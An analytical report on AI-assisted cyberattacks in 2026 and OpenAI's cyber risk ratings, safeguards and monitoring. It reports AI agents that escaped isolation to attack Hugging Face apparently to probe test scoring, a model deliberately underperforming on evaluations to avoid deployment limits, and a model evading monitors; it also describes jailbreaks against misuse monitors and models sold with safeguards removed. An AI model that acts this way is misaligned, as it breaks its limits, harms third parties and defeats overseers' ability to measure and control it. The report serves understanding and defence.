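In August 2026, attackers began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The security company GreyNoise described a campaign that started four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploit and compile the list of targets, and in at least one network gained access to an administrator's account within minutes of first getting in.

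*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by the security company Blackpoint Cyber, describes an attack on the same software in much more detail, though it is unclear whether this was the same campaign. Blackpoint found a server with the attacker's programs, target lists and dated notes. An AI assistant had apparently written the notes so that a later session could continue the work.

The earliest notes date from 31 August, when research on the flaws was still under way. Within hours the project had a program for checking many servers at once, and by the next day the attack was running against 517 targets. The attacker had set the program to handle up to 200 targets at a time and to retry unfinished ones for up to 100 rounds.

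The AI wrote ordinary programs to attack the servers rather than attacking each one itself, and it improved the programs when they failed. This approach is more adaptable than a worm, and it is cheaper than running an agent against every target because the attacker pays for the model only while it is writing or correcting code.

One file sorted 291 failures by cause:

| What went wrong | Targets |
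|---|---|
| The attack ran but the expected result never came back | 161 |
| Commands ran, but the attacker could not create an administrator account | 60 |
| The server did not accept a change to its settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

The attacker may not have finished with the other 226 of the 517 servers, so they should not be counted as successes. The 291 failures include 60 servers on which the attacker could already run commands but had not got everything he wanted. The file divided those 60 further by cause, so the next version of the attack could deal with each problem separately. Going through so many failures by hand would normally take many hours.

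A person was still in charge. The notes refer to material that "the user" had requested and to a scan that the user had interrupted. The campaign also skipped 28 countries, and that list changed over time. Blackpoint Cyber concluded that AI mainly reduced the human effort involved, and that the techniques were familiar. Criminals had already attacked large numbers of PaperCut servers in 2023 through an earlier flaw. The targets in 2026 were again internet-connected servers that lacked a recent patch.

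### Public attack frameworks

Attackers no longer need to build such a system themselves. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free penetration-testing harness, in July 2026, and the FBI has found attackers using it since at least August. The user chooses which systems to attack. One model then divides the job into objectives, other agents plan and carry out the steps, and another reports the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

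ARTEX has no model of its own, so attackers connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or others. The FBI found that they mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek. Clubic's *Le FBI alerte sur l'usage de l'IA dans des attaques* reported that the FBI also warned that people with minimal technical skills can use ARTEX to run complex operations against several targets. The tool can therefore increase the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one makes.

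The largest documented case involves Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. In October 2026, the group stole credentials from ConnectWise, a company whose backup service had broad access to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. It then tried to get into more than 2,250 of those customers' systems, making up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026).

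The figure of 2,250 counts attempts, since the FBI statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* refers to "attempted authentication". The security company Huntress counted at least 162 compromised company accounts. If all of these were among the 2,250, and Huntress missed none, the group succeeded in about 7% of cases. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, most of the group's targeting in its wider campaign failed, but the group gained lasting high-level access at "many organizations".

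A simple script can try passwords just as fast, so the rate of sign-in attempts is the least novel part of the attack. The time taken by the rest of the attack is better evidence of what AI added. In several cases, Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports another case in which an agent went from searching public code for credentials to taking data from a company's cloud storage for secrets in five minutes. The intruder at Capita needed about four and a half hours to reach an administrator's account.

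Other cases suggest that this speed is not unique to one group. According to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes how ARTEX began with one unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it.

Most of the evidence concerns easy targets. Google found that the frameworks exploit simple vulnerabilities, and the FBI considers ARTEX especially effective against forgotten systems such as old partner portals. Some of the ConnectWise customers may have been well defended, but the attackers used access that the customers had already given to a supplier, so the AI did not have to overcome those defences. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reported that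 unidentified attackers had apparently used ARTEX in data thefts from three US intelligence agencies. If confirmed, that would be the strongest evidence about hardened targets, but the article gives no details of how the attackers got in and misstates the year of ARTEX's release.

The frameworks also generate a lot of conspicuous traffic, giving defenders a chance to detect them. Google nevertheless expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The forecast implies that Google did not think it had seen such an attack by November.

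### Stolen AI accounts

Attackers who run many agents need a lot of computing power, and some steal it. Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran AI models on a victim's cloud account. The victims' charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1m in the worst cases. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on "Zero Energy", $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs.

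Thieves also resell this access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security. At those prices, the 73 million tokens in that median run would cost between $7 and about $1,800. The higher price is well above what OpenAI charges, but a buyer on a criminal market avoids giving a name. The cheapest offers are probably for weaker models. A stolen account doesn't remove a model's safeguards, although some sellers offer models with the safeguards already bypassed.

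Amazon found that agents in the most significant ARTEX campaign used stolen AI accounts to search for more credentials, as *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* explains. The company runs decoy servers that imitate AI services, and between 3 October and 5 November, attackers' agents sent them requests that included records of the agents' own operations. An attacker with stolen accounts could add agents without spending more money until the account owners noticed the charges.

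### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

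The incident shows that hundreds of agents can work on a real company's systems without a person coordinating them. But the 700 agents did not necessarily accomplish as much as 700 skilled people would, because many may have repeated one another's work. They also attacked only one company, so it is unclear whether they could have attacked 700 companies just as easily or needed one another's help to break into one.

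The incident is weak evidence about criminals for other reasons too. OpenAI supplied an unreleased model and the computing power to run it, and nobody had to collect money, avoid arrest or make sure the result was useful. People set up the test but did not choose Hugging Face as a target. The incident supports OpenAI's worry about models evading its controls much more strongly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

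### Which attacks were out of reach before?

The table compares the cases on the first four questions.

| Case | Work done by AI | Targets | Defences | Decided by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Almost every stage, including ransom notes | At least 17 victims | Weak remote-access systems | Instructions and direction throughout |
| GTG-1002 | Most of the hands-on work | About 30, several breached | Not published | Targets and a few major steps |
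| exploit_agent | Finding flaws, writing and launching exploits | Not published | Websites without a recent patch | Software and kind of victim |
| PaperCut, Blackpoint's case | Research, programming, analysis of failures | 517 in one run | Servers without a recent patch | Goals and changes of direction |
| Storm-0940 and ConnectWise | Reconnaissance, sign-in attempts, misuse of permissions | More than 2,250 | Varied, and partly bypassed through a supplier | Scope and objective |
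| Hugging Face | Attack and coordination | One | A technology company's live systems | The test, but not the target |

A group with enough skilled people could have carried out almost any of these attacks on outside victims before, but a High rating doesn't depend on new kinds of attack. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that attackers were mostly "going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

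None of the cases includes a cost per victim or a count of the operator's hours. The closest figures come from VULONE, a security vendor that says it got into the server of a China-linked operator. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* reports that this one person ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. One person would struggle to run about four operations a day by hand if each were a full intrusion. But no outside party appears to have confirmed VULONE's account, and "reached" could mean anything from a minor foothold to complete control.

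These cases show that AI has reduced the skilled labour needed to attack many poorly defended systems, probably by a large factor in the PaperCut campaign. They don't show the same for the reasonably hardened targets specified in OpenAI's whole-operation route. exploit_agent comes close to meeting the vulnerability route and lacks only proof that its exploits worked.

### Looking for scale in the totals

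If attackers are running many more operations, the increase should eventually appear in national and industry statistics. According to TechRadar, Google's count of exploited zero-days has risen from an average of at least 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. The 2026 average is about a third higher than in 2023, when the total was 100, or 8.3 a month.

August accounts for much of the rise. If the 2026 average covers January to August, as Google's other figures do, the first seven months averaged about 9.4. One busy month can also reflect just a few attackers, because a single attack may combine several zero-days.

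The zero-day count is a poor measure of the automation that Google found. The PaperCut attackers and exploit_agent used flaws that were already public, so their attacks would not add to it. The count also doesn't reflect the number of victims, so a zero-day used against one ministry counts the same as one used against 10,000 companies.

Disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both. That may be right, but both could have doubled without attackers getting better. If defenders used AI to find and publish twice as many flaws, and attackers kept exploiting the same proportion, the number of exploited flaws would double too. AI would still be a cause of the increase, but through defenders'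 work.

In incidents on Google's cloud service, the share in which attackers got in through a flaw in third-party software rose from 2.9% in the first half of 2025 to 44.5% in the second, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. This rise came too early for the new attack frameworks to explain it, since ARTEX did not exist until 2026. The figures are shares of a subset of incidents, so they could rise even if the total number of incidents did not, and one widely exploited flaw could account for much of the change.

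On 4 November, the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 servers with an exposed ARTEX control panel, belonging to about 815 separate installations. It warned that some were probably being used for legitimate security research, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*. The count shows that many people have installed ARTEX, but it doesn't show whether they have used it to break into anything.

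Ransomware totals would be closer to the harm that matters, but they are also incomplete. Researchers often count the victims that gangs name on their websites, and gangs mainly name organisations that haven't paid. If more victims refused to pay, the count would rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same. A new gang, the arrest of an existing one or a serious flaw in a popular product can also change a year's total by more than AI does.

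Comparing the same attackers before and after they adopted AI would avoid many of these problems. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, and Microsoft tracks it closely enough to know roughly when it started using ARTEX. If Microsoft published how many organisations the group attacked and broke into each month over that period, others could see whether the numbers jumped in the autumn of 2026. They would also need to know whether the group had hired more people, since that could also raise the numbers.

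## How a developer decides that a model has reached the level, and what follows

Records of real attacks appear months after attackers start using a model, so a developer has to rate a new model without them. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

### From past incidents to three tests

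OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm through one of the two routes in its definition, and matched a test to each of the three skills they had required. Professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles test whether a model can find and use exploits, and OpenAI's cyber range tests whether it can automate whole attacks. CVE-Bench, the set of web-application flaws, tests consistency, which lets an attacker spread the damage or avoid detection.

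OpenAI didn't name the incidents, so nobody outside the company can check this analysis. If "severe harm" has the framework's usual meaning, it isn't obvious which cyberattacks would qualify.

Each test has an indicator threshold (OpenAI calls it a canary threshold), a score at which OpenAI can no longer rule out that a model has reached the level. A model that misses any of the three thresholds stays below High. If a model passes all three, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership also look at other evidence, because OpenAI considers excellent results "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

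GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. The other evidence was mixed, since the model failed against detection software on the range and in all of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High level, and applied that level's safeguards.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex this rating as a precaution, because its evidence did not settle what the model can do. Precaution makes sense here, since unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some legitimate users, but a developer can't undo attacks that a badly protected model has already made possible. The drawback is that outsiders learn little from the rating and can't treat it as evidence that the model removed a bottleneck.

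Outsiders also don't know how high the thresholds are. OpenAI gives a figure for one of its biology tests (36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile), but the text of the system card gives none for cybersecurity. This makes it hard to understand OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to keep GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. The model's score on CVE-Bench, the consistency test, was almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex's. Either the threshold lay between those two scores or OpenAI relied on something else, perhaps the cyber range, where the difference was much larger.

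### Either route, but all three skills

A model meets OpenAI's definition of High by either of two routes, but OpenAI's procedure requires it to pass tests of all three skills. A model that could do only what the vulnerability route describes would fail the range test, so OpenAI would rate it below High.

The argument for requiring all three skills is that every past incident OpenAI examined needed them. But the attackers and their tools supplied those skills between them, and a model doesn't have to provide a skill that its user already has.

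The two rules lead to different mistakes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of failing each test, a harmless model has a 10% chance of passing it, and the errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous model rated below High | Harmless model rated High |
|---|---|---|
| The model must pass all three tests | 27% | 0.1% |
| Passing any one test is enough | 0.1% | 27% |

In practice, the errors are probably correlated, since a poor harness would lower all three scores, and that would bring these figures closer together. Still, requiring a model to pass all three evaluations is a lenient rule for a level that is supposed to err on the side of caution, and OpenAI applies that caution only to models that have already passed all three.

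The consistency test seems the most likely to miss a dangerous model. OpenAI scores it on first attempts, which is reasonable for well-monitored targets. But the ransomware crew in the earlier example more than tripled its output with a system that succeeded in one run in ten.

A model could also fail a test on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo didn't report deliberate underperformance on the cyber tests, but if a model did underperform there, failing one test would be enough to keep it below High.

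OpenAI's later decisions fit the definition better than they fit the three-test procedure. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High although they couldn't by themselves carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. Most of the evidence it gave for Astra's Critical rating concerned exploits.

### The ratings so far

| Date | Model | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | Missed at least one threshold |
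| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | Not consistent enough |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Passed all three tests |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical not ruled out | Internal tests and expert assessments |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical | New exploits against a hardened browser and operating system |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without human help |

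OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) predicted that a model would soon cross the High threshold, and GPT-5.3-Codex came out seven weeks later. OpenAI still uses the cautious wording for lesser models. On 22 September it said it was "treating" GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models related to Astra, as High.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in two steps. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. The rating of GPT-5.3-Codex had not rested on such a finding.

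OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system. They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could use the source code, the web and up to 64 subordinate agents.

Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user higher privileges.

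This is good evidence that Astra can work without human intervention, but weaker evidence for the rest of the vulnerability route in the Critical definition, which requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems. In Irregular's broader tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

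Someone reading the definition strictly could therefore have kept Astra at High. OpenAI chose the higher rating, a reassuring sign that it is willing to act on incomplete evidence. AISI's later results on "Zero Energy" support that rating under the definition's other criterion, which covers whole operations.

A Critical rating doesn't prevent a model's release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the finding. By then, it had been strengthening its safeguards for almost four weeks, and it judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

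Channel NewsAsia reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, so a lower rating would have been hard to defend. OpenAI at first released the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

### The safeguards that follow a rating

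The table compares the safeguards for the first model that OpenAI treated as High with those for the first Critical one.

| Purpose | GPT-5.3-Codex, High | Astra, Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Training to refuse harmful actions against other people's systems | More robust training, with stricter limits for risky accounts |
| Detecting misuse | Automated checks of requests and answers | The same, plus detectors that read the model's internal activity |
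| Controlling the model's own actions | Delayed monitoring of use inside OpenAI | Monitoring inside OpenAI and for customers, with the power to stop a task |
| Protecting the weights | Access controls and monitoring | Encryption and stricter isolation as well |
| Limiting access | Identity checks for frequent high-risk users | Advanced cyber work for a few testers first, then for vetted defenders |

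OpenAI had first used the detectors that read internal activity on the GPT-5.6 models, so they aren't unique to the Critical level.

These measures target sustained campaigns by capable attackers. OpenAI distinguishes such campaigns from ordinary cyber abuse, which it says includes phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI's general usage rules prohibit ordinary abuse, but the special safeguards' emphasis on sustained campaigns is odd for the High level, where the stated danger is a greater volume of existing attacks.

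The safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex had clear weaknesses. On deliberately difficult examples, the main misuse monitor caught 89% of the risky answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were risky. These false alarms can delay the discovery of a real attacker. OpenAI also paid testers to look for *universal jailbreaks*, methods of bypassing the safeguards that work for many different requests. In 1,375 hours, the testers found six that worked fully against the monitor. The UK's AISI developed one in about ten hours that succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

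OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that such methods are hard to find, that people who use them still risk being detected and banned, and that it can fix weaknesses quickly once it knows about them. AISI found one in ten hours, which is evidence against the first argument, although its testers are more skilled than most attackers and had special access.

Astra seems much harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak broad and powerful enough to meet OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks through automated searches and says it has addressed them.

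### Access for defenders

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, so OpenAI varies its restrictions by user. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers for vetted users. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as finding flaws and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security research, including exploit development.

The access tier makes a large difference to what a user gets from the same model. Of the tasks that involved building an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, even Blue users got a full result on only 3.5% of requests.

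Much of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to tell defenders from attackers. OpenAI expects its vetting to be a serious obstacle but acknowledges that some malicious users may get through. A defender's stolen account would be as useful to an attacker as a false identity, and Blue users must turn on extra account security. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added more identity checks and, according to Business Today, restricted the high-risk tools to approved network addresses.

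Defenders complain that the limits are too tight. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported the more serious objection that attackers can use freely downloadable models with their safeguards removed, while defenders have to work within Daybreak Blue's limits. This objection matters more if the downloadable models are nearly as capable as OpenAI's, because the restrictions would then mostly burden honest users.

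Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the extra safeguards on Astra may also slow, pause or stop work unrelated to security, especially work by long-running agents.

### Monitoring the model itself

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began monitoring every internal use of Astra in which the model can use tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

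An hour is a long time to leave a fast agent running, although GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on "Zero Energy" took more than five hours. OpenAI took about a week to learn of the Hugging Face attack, which is a far worse delay.

The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before acting, and OpenAI found that this reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to. Without such instructions, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

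OpenAI has also trained its newer models to stay within the task they are given. It built a simulated test resembling the Hugging Face incident. In the test, an agent given a very hard task can attack surrounding systems instead of solving it. Business Today reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in 99.93% of runs, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That is still about one violation in every 1,400 runs of a test designed to provoke violations, and the Hugging Face incident involved about 1,200 agents. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* adds that OpenAI worries that models may recognise a test and behave differently.

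### The instruction to halt development

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra, but never all of it.

Two sets of restrictions overlapped that summer. The first followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error stage of training) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. According to Fortune (2026), it also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in.

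The second set followed the 7 August announcement about Astra. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework requires. Many workloads were still on hold on 18 August. The largest training run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical.

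Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the instruction took effect, though OpenAI could argue that it complied in either case. If the instruction applied only from the finding on 1 September, OpenAI had already specified its safeguards and had nothing to halt. If it applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule the level out, a complete halt might have lasted less than a day, because OpenAI announced the new controls at the same time.

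The instruction itself is weak because it requires the company to specify safeguards before development continues, but not to show that they work. OpenAI's actual rule was stricter in that respect, because it kept each piece of work paused until it met the new requirements. It was also more lenient, because work that already met them never stopped.

OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models again in late September, after more incidents with agents that had got out of control. The Insider reports that training resumed in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet. Both of the year's broad pauses followed incidents, while test results alone led to more selective pauses.

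### Objections to the process

The most common complaint about these ratings is that developers rate their own models. OpenAI chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. A higher rating means delays, computing costs and annoyed customers, so the company has a reason to rate its models too low. It may also have a reason to rate them too high, because a Critical rating can make a model sound impressive.

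OpenAI's record doesn't show an obvious bias towards low ratings. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof and rated Astra Critical when a narrower reading was available. It also published Irregular's less favourable results alongside its own. But outsiders see only a summary of the internal report on safeguards, because the full version contains details that could help attackers, so they have to take the company's word on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Once OpenAI has decided to release a model, that question matters more than the rating. Comparing OpenAI's ratings with those of Google, Anthropic and Meta doesn't help much, because their thresholds measure different things.

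Another objection is that nobody can grade fairly against undefined terms. In its decision about Astra, OpenAI counted a browser and an operating system as hardened targets. Irregular reported no success against "fully hardened" ones, and the framework provides no way to decide which standard applies. A precise definition would create another problem, because developers could train or test a model to stay just short of it. Still, OpenAI could publish the defences on each target it uses and its reasons for counting the target as hardened, leaving out whatever would help an attacker.

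Tests also become less useful as models improve. By September, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests behind its first High rating, because models scored too close to the maximum. ExploitBench could not show the limit of Astra's ability either, because Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

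A saturated test can still identify a weak model, but it can't measure how far a strong one exceeds the threshold. OpenAI replaced the saturated tests with tests on newer flaws and the expert-led research on the browser and operating system. That research is more realistic, but outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI has withheld the product names and configurations. The ratings therefore depend more on the judgement of OpenAI's staff than they did in February.

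Critics can also argue that OpenAI changes its rules when they become inconvenient. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said it had recently realised that its framework was ambiguous about which models needed safeguards for use inside the company. The wording could be read as covering any model rated High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI said it had meant only those that also had long-range autonomy. In the same document, it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy.

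This made the internal safeguards conditional on something OpenAI couldn't measure well. Five months later, its models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says later testing indicates that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that the test could measure their full abilities. The stricter reading of the framework might not have prevented the attack, because such tests need some safeguards switched off, but it would have forced OpenAI to consider the problem earlier.

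In OpenAI's defence, it disclosed the ambiguity itself and was already monitoring much of its internal use, though with a delay. It has also tightened its rules since the incident. The Astra system card says the framework requires safeguards for internal use of that model because of its cyber skills and ability to act autonomously.

### What outside testing and law add

Two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. CAISI ran its own cyber tests and used the model to look for new flaws in real software. It found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens, which suggests that a short test would have underestimated its abilities.

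Outside testers can find what a developer has missed, as AISI did when it found a jailbreak, and they have less reason to want a particular answer. But they depend on the developer for early access, and they don't decide the rating.

So far, the law mainly affects what developers must publish. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules. Publication makes it easier for others to notice when a company changes or ignores a threshold, but OpenAI wrote the framework's tiers itself and still decides which tier a model belongs to.

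In *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, OpenAI proposes that governments require developers to secure the systems they control, and that public institutions get more capacity to test models before release and support independent assessments. Rules that applied to every developer would also help OpenAI commercially, because its competitors would face similar costs and delays.

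## Whether more automated attacks would cause severe harm

OpenAI's High level rests on a prediction that no test of a model can confirm: once a model removes the bottleneck, attacks will multiply until the harm becomes severe. OpenAI hasn't set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. Skilled labour limits the number of attacks.
2. AI models can supply that labour cheaply.
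3. No other limit stops the growth soon afterwards.
4. Defenders don't gain as much from AI as attackers do.
5. The total harm can therefore become severe.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good where targets are poorly defended. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said on 30 November 2026 that attack frameworks such as ARTEX let intruders attack more organisations, faster and by more routes, but don't change their methods or the flaws they exploit. The rest of the argument is less settled. It also leaves out how much each extra attack harms its victim, and the total harm depends on this even if the first four steps are true.

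### What else could limit attackers

Google's analysts say that attackers using these frameworks are giving up stealth for speed and leaving plenty of traces, and Google has deployed detection rules for ARTEX, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Ireland's cybersecurity agency recommends honeypots, fake systems that no legitimate user has a reason to access, because agents moving quickly are likely to access them, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). The UK's NCSC adds that these traps use up an agent's time and its limited number of attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

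Traces of an attack only help defenders who act on them in time. According to MeriTalk, the security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. Detection therefore does little to stop a quick theft from an easy target unless the owner lets software respond automatically.

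Detection should matter more on well-defended networks, where AI is slower. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on "Zero Energy" lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for a competent security team to step in. The NCSC thinks attacks of this kind would probably be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But Google expects attackers to become stealthier, and it is unclear how much an agent slows down when its operator tells it to avoid detection.

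The difficulty of turning access into money limits profits more directly than it limits harm. A company that refuses to pay a ransom still has to rebuild its systems. If attacks stopped being profitable, criminals would eventually run fewer of them, but many victims would already have lost money by then. States and vandals don't need the income.

Police can still stop some operators by arresting them. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and most of the attacks involved ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Automation lets a few people carry out many attacks, so each arrest should prevent more attacks than it used to. Police can do much less about operators whose own government protects them, presumably including the China-aligned groups that use the same tool.

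Attackers use stolen AI accounts to get around the cost of computing, which used to look like a stronger limit. In September, Google called the price of the best models and of powerful hardware one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The attacker who built a credential-theft operation in under six hours also ran it from the victim's cloud account, which made the traffic appear to come from a legitimate address.

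Withdrawing the tools hasn't worked either. ARTEX's developer took the original down in October, but others still distribute copies and a commercial version (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). In November, the intelligence firm Infrawatch was tracking 8,105 machines running such frameworks, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

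### How long attackers must wait for a capable model

Attackers can avoid OpenAI's safeguards by using an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, run privately and modify so that it no longer tends to refuse requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

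GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an equivalent open model would appear between January and April 2027. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC used a lag of four to six months and said only that such capabilities would probably reach open models during 2027.

Even that may be too early for the hardest skills. AISI and its US counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a stronger open model than GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it was far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks and could not complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench. Safeguards did not hold back its performance, since the model helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. The lag in exploit development can be longer than the average lag across many tasks.

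Many attackers aren't waiting for the best model. The DeepSeek models that dominate on attackers' ARTEX systems are cheap and show no obvious guardrails, according to the FBI. Access to models therefore hardly limits attacks on neglected systems. It does limit attacks on hardened targets, but probably for months rather than years.

### Why the advantage can change sides

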